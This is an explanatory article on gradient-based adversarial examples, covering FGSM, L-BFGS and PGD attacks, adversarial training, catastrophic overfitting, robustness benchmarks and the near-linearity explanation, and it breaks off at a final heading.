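# Gradient-based adversarial examples in images, tabular data, decision trees and reinforcement learning

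## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output, although the right answer has not changed. In the best-known cases, an attacker starts with a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and adds a pattern too faint for people to notice. The network then mislabels the photograph, for example as an ostrich. The change is called the perturbation and written η, so the adversarial example made from an input x is x + η. Security researchers classify this as evasion, which means tampering with the inputs to a model in use, and distinguish it from poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data.

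Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term while helping to write the 2013 paper that made the phenomenon famous. He now prefers a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change. The older requirement that the change be small is still useful in experiments. Nobody has labelled the altered image, but if it is close enough to an image with a known label, experimenters can assume the same label applies. Goodfellow calls the contest between attacker and defender under this restriction a toy game, useful for basic research but unlike most real attacks.

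### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x, called features, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For a 28×28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit, the features are 784 brightness values and the labels are the digits 0 to 9. A neural network computes the label through successive layers of simple arithmetic, using constants called weights, θ, that are set during training. Training measures error with a loss J(θ, x, y), which rises as the probability the model gives the correct label y falls.

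The loss depends on both the weights and the input, so it has a gradient with respect to each. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each variable. Training keeps the inputs fixed and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the trained weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to one particular input, written ∇ₓJ, and shifts that input's features in the direction that raises the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

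A model with two features shows how the gradient with respect to the input differs from the gradient with respect to the weights. Its weights are w = (2, −1), and it gives the correct label the probability σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. For the input x = (1, 1), the score is 1 and the probability is 0.73. With the loss J = −log σ(w·x), the gradient with respect to the weights is (−0.27, −0.27), while the gradient with respect to the input is (−0.54, 0.27). So the loss rises fastest when the first feature falls and the second rises by half as much. Adding η = (−0.6, 0.3) to the input lowers the score to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the model now predicts the wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which requires only one such gradient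 computation per image.

Some models, such as decision trees and tree ensembles, have no useful slopes. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that each compare one feature with a threshold, and each path ends in a fixed output. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or a set of gradient-boosted trees, adds up or averages the outputs of many trees. As a feature changes, the output stays the same until the feature crosses a threshold, and then the output jumps.

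Other models produce actions instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward, and its policy is the function that maps what it observes to what it does next. The policy may be a neural network with usable gradients, but its output moves a robot or a game character and so affects what the agent observes afterwards.

### How large is a change, and what does the attacker know?

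The budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, and it means little until one says how to measure size. Four norms are in common use. For the perturbation η = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) they give these values:

| Norm | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| L2 | Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 |

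According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a limit on L2 or L∞ usually produces a faint change across all the pixels, whereas a limit on L1 produces a few heavily altered pixels, similar to salt-and-pepper noise. None of these norms reliably measures changes in meaning. Among handwritten digits, excluding 1s, Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2, while random noise with an L2 length of 4.8 left a 4 still a 4. The harmless noise was therefore a larger change in L2 than the change of digit. L∞ ranks the two cases correctly, since the noise altered no pixel by more than 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits differed by 0.76 in at least one pixel. Goodfellow discourages L2 for this reason, but considers L∞ relevant mainly to object recognition.

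An attack is white-box if the attacker has full access to the model's parameters, and black-box otherwise. White-box access is a strong assumption, and according to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the usual reason for making it is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Black-box attackers can often send inputs to the model and read its label or confidence score. What they are allowed to do varies from paper to paper, and Goodfellow complains that the term "black-box" has no consistent meaning. Even black-box attackers know something about the model. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its features are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures it was trained on.

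An attacker without the model's parameters cannot compute ∇ₓJ, but can estimate it from many queries. The attacker can also train a surrogate model on similar data or on the target's outputs, use the surrogate's gradient to make an adversarial example, and submit that example to the target. This method relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

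### Spam and malware filters

Researchers studied how to evade classifiers before the term "adversarial example" existed. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for each feature of a message he changes. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from separate features such as words. They computed the set of changes that gets a message through with the smallest total penalty, and their spammer makes those changes only if the value of delivery exceeds the penalty. They also assumed that he knows the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped that assumption and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear filter to attack it. In separate work on two kinds of spam filter, they found that adding words typical of legitimate mail could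 get half of the blocked spam past either one, without any feedback from the filter.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) introduced gradients to this line of research. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that used counts of keywords in a file's structure as features. They allowed the attack only to raise these counts, because inserting an object into a PDF is easy but removing one tends to corrupt the file. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The attack was nearly as effective when it used a surrogate classifier trained on 100 files instead of full knowledge of the target. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because the gradient was close to zero for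 most malicious files and the attack stalled. Biggio and colleagues overcame this by adding a term that moved each file towards the legitimate ones.

### The discovery in deep networks

Christian Szegedy's group used gradients for a different reason. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to visualise what deep networks learn, and expected that the object in an image or its background would have to change visibly before a network gave the image a different label. Instead, the group found that almost invisible changes were enough to change the label.

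Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, began with an image x whose m pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and chose a wrong label l. They wanted the smallest change that yields l:

minimise ‖η‖₂ subject to f(x + η) = l and x + η ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The condition on x + η keeps every pixel in its legal range. The condition on the label is the troublesome one, because a label either flips or does not, and so provides no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a loss:

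minimise c|η| + J(θ, x + η, l) subject to x + η ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The loss here is computed for the wrong label l, so the attacker lowers it. The number c sets how heavily the size of the change is penalised. For each c, they used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the function's curvature from recent gradients and keeps every pixel within its allowed range. They then searched over c for a small change that still produced l. (The paper refers to the minimum c, which looks like a slip, because a larger c penalises size more, so the smallest change should go with the largest c that still works.) If the loss were convex, with a single valley, this procedure would find the smallest change exactly. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the change found is small but not guaranteed to be the smallest.

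Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried. For AlexNet, a leading network for labelling photographs at the time, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. In their digit experiments, they define distortion as the root mean square change per pixel. By that definition, 0.0065 is less than two of the 255 steps of an ordinary digital image. They chose the examples shown in the paper at random, and AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich.

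Their fuller measurements are on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units fell to 0% accuracy at an average distortion of 0.065. The search for each image continues until the model fails, so the small distortion is more informative than the 0% accuracy. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about fifteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. A plain linear classifier was also vulnerable, failing at a distortion of 0.062. A strong penalty on its weights raised this figure to 0.14, but the classifier then got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong.

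Szegedy and colleagues next fed the images made for each model to the others. The percentages are the errors of the model named at the head of each column:

| Images distorted for | Linear classifier | Network, 100 units per layer | Network, 200 units per layer | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 0.062 |
| Network, 100 units per layer | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 0.058 |
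| Network, 200 units per layer | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 0.065 |
| No model (random noise) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1 |

Both networks classified all the undistorted training images correctly, and larger random noise caused them no errors, so an error rate of 20.3% can be attributed to the adversarial distortions. The linear classifier misclassified 6.7% of the undistorted training images, so a small part of the error rates in its column is not due to the distortions. The adversarial images also transferred unevenly, with those made for the networks causing far more errors in the linear classifier than the reverse.

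All of these models had learned from the same digits, which might explain the shared errors. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Test images distorted to fool a network trained on one half gave a network of the same design trained on the other half an error rate of 5.9%, a modest rise from 2.1% on clean images. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced 2.7%. The enlarged perturbations produced a 98% error rate in a network of a different design trained on the same half as the first. Shared training data therefore helps transfer a great deal but is not necessary for it, and larger perturbations transfer better. The smallest change that fools one model only just does so, and may not fool another. For this reason, Biggio and Roli think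 it is a mistake to judge security by minimal perturbations, since a real attacker would use the whole perturbation budget and aim for a confident error.

Szegedy and colleagues left open the question of why adversarial examples exist. They guessed that adversarial inputs are extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary input, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. They also computed, for each layer of AlexNet, an upper limit on how much the layer can stretch a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and they multiply across the network's eight layers. Small limits would have proved the network safe, but limits this large don't prove it either safe or unsafe, as the paper acknowledges.

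### What images make easy

The attack on AlexNet depended on three assumptions that hold for image classifiers. One is that features vary freely. A pixel can take any value in its range, regardless of the pixels around it, and the result is still an image. According to NIST, this continuity is why gradient methods apply directly to images. The features in a table of loan applicants are much more constrained. There is no marital status halfway between single and married, and a change to monthly income may contradict the annual figure in the next column. The PDF files were a mild case of the same problem, because an attacker could add to them but could hardly remove anything.

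The attack also needs a differentiable model, because L-BFGS uses gradients. Biggio and colleagues restricted their own method in the same way. They thought it could be extended to decision trees with a suitable search heuristic, but did not pursue it.

Finally, Dalvi and colleagues call classification "stateless" because the label a filter gives one message does not affect the next message. An attacker can therefore work on a single input and stop as soon as the label is wrong. An attacker facing a reinforcement learning policy has to consider when to interfere as well as how, because one wrong action may do no harm or may put the agent in a position from which it cannot recover.

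## How does the fast gradient sign method work, and what did it show?

The L-BFGS attack computes many gradients for each image. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this search with a formula that needs only one gradient. They found the formula by first working out the best attack on a linear model.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a score, w·x. A perturbation changes the score to w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η, so the attacker gains w·η. Suppose that no feature may move by more than ε, which is an L∞ budget. Each feature adds to the gain separately, so the attacker does best by moving every feature the full distance, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative:

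η = ε sign(w).

Here sign(w) replaces each weight with +1, −1 or 0. The i-th feature then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, and the total gain is

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where n is the number of features and m is the mean absolute weight. (The paper prints η = sign(w) at this step, but its result includes the ε.)

The gain grows with the number of features, while the budget ε stays the same. The table shows the gain for ε = 0.007 and m = 0.1, alongside the typical effect of random noise that independently moves each feature up or down by ε with equal probability. Most of the random contributions cancel, so their sum is typically about εm√n if all the weights have the same magnitude.

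| Features | Example | Gain from the attack, εmn | Typical effect of random noise, εm√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | a row of a small table | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 784 | an MNIST digit | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 150,528 | a colour photograph, 224×224 pixels | 105 | 0.27 |

If the model uses σ to turn its score into a probability, and that probability starts at 0.50, the attack raises it to 0.504 with 20 features, 0.63 with 784 and practically 1 with 150,528. The calculation keeps m at 0.1 in all three cases, so a model whose weights shrink as the number of features grows would be less vulnerable.

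Goodfellow and colleagues chose the L∞ norm because of how digital images store brightness. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a perturbation smaller than this in every pixel should not change a classifier's prediction. It can still change a linear classifier's prediction if enough pixels shift in the directions given by the signs of their weights.

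### From a linear score to a neural network

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but its loss has a slope for each pixel. Close to the input x, the loss is approximately

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y).

The right-hand side is linear in η, with the gradient in the place of the weights. The best perturbation within the L∞ budget is therefore

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

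In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and keeps only the sign of each component. The attacker then multiplies these signs by ε, adds the result to the image and clips any pixel that falls outside its valid range.

In the two-feature model from before, with w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 1), the gradient of the loss with respect to the input was (−0.54, 0.27), so its signs are (−1, 1). With ε = 0.4, FGSM moves the input to (0.6, 1.4), which lowers the score from 1 to −0.2 and the probability of the correct label from 0.73 to 0.45. The second feature moves as far as the first, although its gradient is half as large in magnitude. This is the right choice under an L∞ budget, which limits the change to each feature separately. With an L2 budget, the best step would be proportional to the gradient.

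For a network, FGSM is only as good as the linear approximation. For logistic regression, which passes a linear score through σ, it is exact. If the labels y are −1 and 1 and the score is w·x + b, the loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The worst perturbation within the budget changes this to

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

The norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so ε‖w‖₁ is εmn again. (The paper's printed formula also multiplies this term by y, which gives it the wrong sign when y = −1.)

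### What the attack did in 2014

In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues used a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, labelled the photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they applied FGSM with ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled the new image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An ε of 0.007 is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers, so people can't see the difference.

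Goodfellow and colleagues measured how often the attack works on the whole test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Two of the models are maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. Confidence is the average probability the model gave to its wrong answers.

| Task | Model | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence |
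|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | softmax classifier (linear) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, ten digits | maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| MNIST, 3s against 7s | logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

Before the attack, the logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of the 3s and 7s. Since FGSM is exact for this model, no other perturbation of the same L∞ size could have caused more errors. People would not recognise the perturbation as related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

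The values of ε are on different scales, and only the change to the panda image is invisible. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range and plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 images had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

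FGSM is fast, but other attacks succeed more often. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported that FGSM caused an error rate of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. A method that took repeated small steps towards the label the network considered least likely fooled the network more than 99% of the time.

### Training on the attack

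Because FGSM is so cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples at every step of training. They replaced the ordinary loss with a weighted average of the loss on the original input and the loss on its FGSM version:

J̃(θ, x, y) = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives equal weight to the losses on clean and perturbed images (α = 0.5) and tests no other values. For each batch of images, the training program computes the FGSM perturbations with the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the combined loss. It uses the new weights to compute perturbations for the next batch. This adds a second backward pass to each update, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

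The first benefit of adversarial training was fewer mistakes on ordinary digits. It cut a maxout network's error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits. The network already used dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error rate of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs. This was the best published result for models that receive no information about how the pixels are arranged, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

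The gain did not carry over to ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by slightly less than one percentage point. They suggest that it improves accuracy on clean images when a model has few labelled examples and tends to overfit, but otherwise makes the training data harder to fit.

The second benefit was resistance to the attack. The error rate on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. To test whether any noise of this size would work as well, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two more networks on randomly altered digits. For one, they randomly added ε to or subtracted it from each pixel, and the network's error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2%. For the other, they added noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε to each pixel, and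 the error rate was 90.4%. Random noise barely changes a linear score, so training on it does little to protect the network against a perturbation aimed along the gradient.

They also compared adversarial training with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. The formula for logistic regression under attack contains the same norm, but inside ζ. When the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, ζ is close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect, whereas weight decay penalises the weights whatever the margin. In the maxout network's first layer, a weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the training error above 5%, while adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

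Another 2014 result hints at a weakness in the defence. The adversarially trained network had a 19.6% error rate on FGSM examples made for the original, undefended network, slightly higher than its 17.9% error rate on examples made for the trained network itself. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who uses another model's gradient, so the gap, though small, suggests that FGSM was no longer finding the worst perturbations for the trained network.

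### Resistance to one step

Kurakin and colleagues tested this with Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. They trained it on a mixture of clean images and images altered by a one-step attack. The attack is similar to FGSM, but it lowers the loss for the least likely label instead of raising the loss for the true one. They drew the budget for each image at random from 0 to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. The table compares the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 with that of the adversarially trained one. The attacks in the table use a budget of 16/255.

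| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Repeated small FGSM steps | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Repeated small steps towards the least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The trained network seemed to have almost solved the problem when tested with the one-step attack, but it did little better than the ordinary network against the repeated attacks. At a budget of 2/255, the strongest repeated attack reduced the trained network's accuracy to 29.1% and the ordinary network's to 23.3%.

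One network trained on FGSM examples classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered with a budget of 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the computation is so simple that the perturbation contains clues to the label. The network can learn to recognise these clues, which make the altered image easier to classify than the original. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they tested with attacks that did not use the true label, or with attacks that took repeated steps, whose results are more varied. They therefore advise against using FGSM to test robustness.

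*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) casts doubt on part of this explanation, because the same effect appeared in a network trained on examples made without the true labels. On this paper's account, one-step training can change the gradients so that an FGSM step from the clean image lowers the loss instead of raising it, and the network need not have learned any clue.

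Label leaking explains little of the 2014 result. Kurakin and colleagues revisited the adversarially trained MNIST model and found no more than 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits. The model made more mistakes on FGSM examples than on clean ones at most of the perturbation sizes they tried.

The more general problem is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads an attacker to them. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites research that attributes most of the apparent robustness from one-step training to gradient masking.

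### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by stating what a robust model should achieve against every allowed perturbation, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. They wrote the goal as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + η, y), where the maximum is over all η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε.

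The attacker's inner problem is to find the perturbation of each input that gives the highest loss, and the defender's outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low even under those perturbations. FGSM roughly solves the inner problem, because it treats the loss as linear across the whole allowed region and takes a single step to the edge of that region.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and computes a new gradient after each one. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

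xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is now the length of a step. The projection Π returns the image to the allowed region. With an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. If the loss curves, PGD can follow the curve while FGSM keeps to the direction it took at the start. An attacker can also run PGD from several random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

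A neural network's loss may have many separate peaks within the budget, so PGD might miss the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated peaks, but the losses there were very similar. The team conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks. The experiments do not rule out an isolated higher peak that gradients rarely lead to.

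They then trained networks on PGD examples. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, an ordinary network was only 6.4% accurate under FGSM. The PGD-trained network was 95.6% accurate under FGSM and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts.

CIFAR-10 was harder, and a network trained with seven PGD steps per image and perturbations of up to 8/255 classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing it with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points, even though it had been trained on a stronger attack.

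Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on FGSM examples. With large perturbation budgets, the trained networks had no resistance to PGD. With small budgets, FGSM often found nearly the same perturbations as PGD, because the loss was close to linear over the shorter distance. Small networks trained on PGD examples learned to give every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify ordinary images well. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on examples from iterative attacks on ImageNet without success, and thought that much larger models might be necessary.

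### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD with seven steps makes training about seven times slower, which gave researchers a reason to return to FGSM. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that training with FGSM worked on CIFAR-10 when they started the attack from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. The table gives their results for a budget of 8/255, with accuracy measured under 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

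| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

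The two networks that ended at zero had at first become more accurate under PGD, before their accuracy suddenly collapsed, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training before the collapse preserved some robustness, and the network whose perturbations started from the original images kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD. Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped because it exposed the network to perturbations from the whole allowed region, whereas plain FGSM always moves each pixel by exactly ε.

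Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation and rejected it. They trained a network with PGD but pushed every final perturbation out to the full ε in each pixel, so training included no smaller changes. The network kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, practically the same as the 50.48% from normal PGD training. They argue that a random start helps by shortening the average perturbation, and that the linear approximation is better over short distances. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM without a random start and with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 gave 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start. The random start also stopped working when they raised ε to 10/255.

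Andriushchenko and Flammarion took measurements during a collapse. At around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. If the loss is linear, the two gradients point the same way and FGSM finds the best perturbation exactly. At the collapse, this agreement fell sharply. The network had become so curved around each image that one long step no longer raised its loss, although many short steps still did. Adding a penalty that keeps the gradients aligned prevented the collapse and made FGSM training work at larger budgets.

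This explains how FGSM training fails, but researchers still disagree about why the weights move towards such solutions. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model responds to a hidden trigger, and says a systematic explanation is still missing. According to *SORA* (2026), training with several steps can also collapse, though less often.

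Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network's weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss was almost flat along this line, so nothing pushed the weights back as they drifted.

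Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops too far. With this rule, a one-step method that had collapsed in half of its runs did not collapse in any of four runs, and it reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The rule works only with a training method designed to keep the average robust. It fails for plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts as well. Pan's measurements also show that testing with a weak attack can overstate robustness. After the collapse, the network had 86% accuracy under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD defeated it.

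### Robust accuracy in 2026

Most recent work on image robustness reports accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defended models. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The same 2024 method, MeanSparse, holds first place in every category:

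| Images and budget | Clean accuracy of top entry | Robust accuracy of top entry | Clean accuracy of best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so a better one may exist elsewhere. The robust accuracies are upper limits, because a stronger attack could find perturbations that AutoAttack missed.

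The top entry on CIFAR-10 scores 75.28%, almost 30 percentage points above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, and it was tested against a stronger attack. Fast training has improved less. The FGSM-trained model from Wong and colleagues scores 43.21% on RobustBench, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), so Pan's 50.45% is a gain of about seven points in six years. Pan's model trails the top entry partly because his network is much smaller than the leading ones.

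Defended models still make more mistakes on clean images than undefended ones. The best undefended classifiers in the table often have a different design from the defended ones, so Bunzel also compared models of the same design. For the 41 CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 with an exact match, the defended model was on average 7.92 percentage points less accurate on clean images. For the 30 ImageNet entries, the difference was 8.52 points.

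The budgets in these tests are small, and robustness falls quickly as they grow. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for a medium-sized network trained with ten-step PGD. The network's accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. At 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range, it was 11.48%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories.

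## Is the near-linearity of neural networks the right explanation?

Goodfellow and colleagues offered FGSM as evidence that adversarial examples exist because neural networks are close enough to linear for many small, aligned changes to add up as they do in a linear model. In their account, networks trained on the same task also learn similar weights, so a perturbation aimed at one tends to fool others.

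"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) argues in its introduction that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. In its abstract, it makes the stronger claim that linearity is the primary cause of neural networks' vulnerability. The first claim could be true even if most adversarial examples had some other cause.

Deep networks are nearly linear by design. The popular ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region its output is an exactly linear function of the input plus a constant. Designers like these units because they are easy to train. For the same reason, they tune older sigmoid units to stay in the middle of their S-shaped curve, where it is almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the near-linearity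 that makes models easy to train also makes them easy to attack.

The theory also contradicts Szegedy's guess that adversarial inputs are extremely rare. If a network is nearly linear, any sufficiently large perturbation that points broadly along the gradient should cause a misclassification, so adversarial examples should fill wide regions. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along its FGSM direction. The network's ten class scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

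### The 2014 tests

If near-linearity causes adversarial errors, a model that is far from linear should behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly to inputs near a stored centre, and its response fades in every direction away from it. With ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The maxout network's confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%.

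The RBF network was therefore still easy to fool, though it was hardly ever confident when it was wrong. It also generalised poorly, because it recognised little that wasn't near its centres. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every version that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested two rival explanations. The first was that adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks, so averaging several networks' predictions would remove the problem. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of examples made to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of examples made to fool only one member. The second was that a model would resist adversarial examples if it learned what real digits look like as well as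 how to tell them apart. A generative model of this kind misclassified only 0.88% of clean digits but 97.5% of FGSM digits. These results count against both explanations, but they don't directly show that linearity is the cause.

### Proofs for random networks

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved a version of the sufficiency claim in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). They studied untrained networks with d inputs, one hidden layer and random weights that label an input by the sign of their output. For input vectors of length √d, the output and the length of its gradient are both typically around 1. If the gradient stayed the same, a step of some constant length along it would flip the output's sign.

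The main part of the proof shows that the gradient stays nearly the same over distances much shorter than √d. The perturbation is therefore about 1/√d of the input's length, which shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With ReLU units, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but it changes little overall during the step. The ReLU proof requires somewhat more hidden units than inputs, but not exponentially many. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) gives a similar result for a wider range of units.

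Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. The theorems show that near-linearity is enough to make an output fragile, but they concern random networks, which have no task and therefore no correct outputs. They do not establish that trained networks are fragile for the same reason.

### How straight is the path to an adversarial example?

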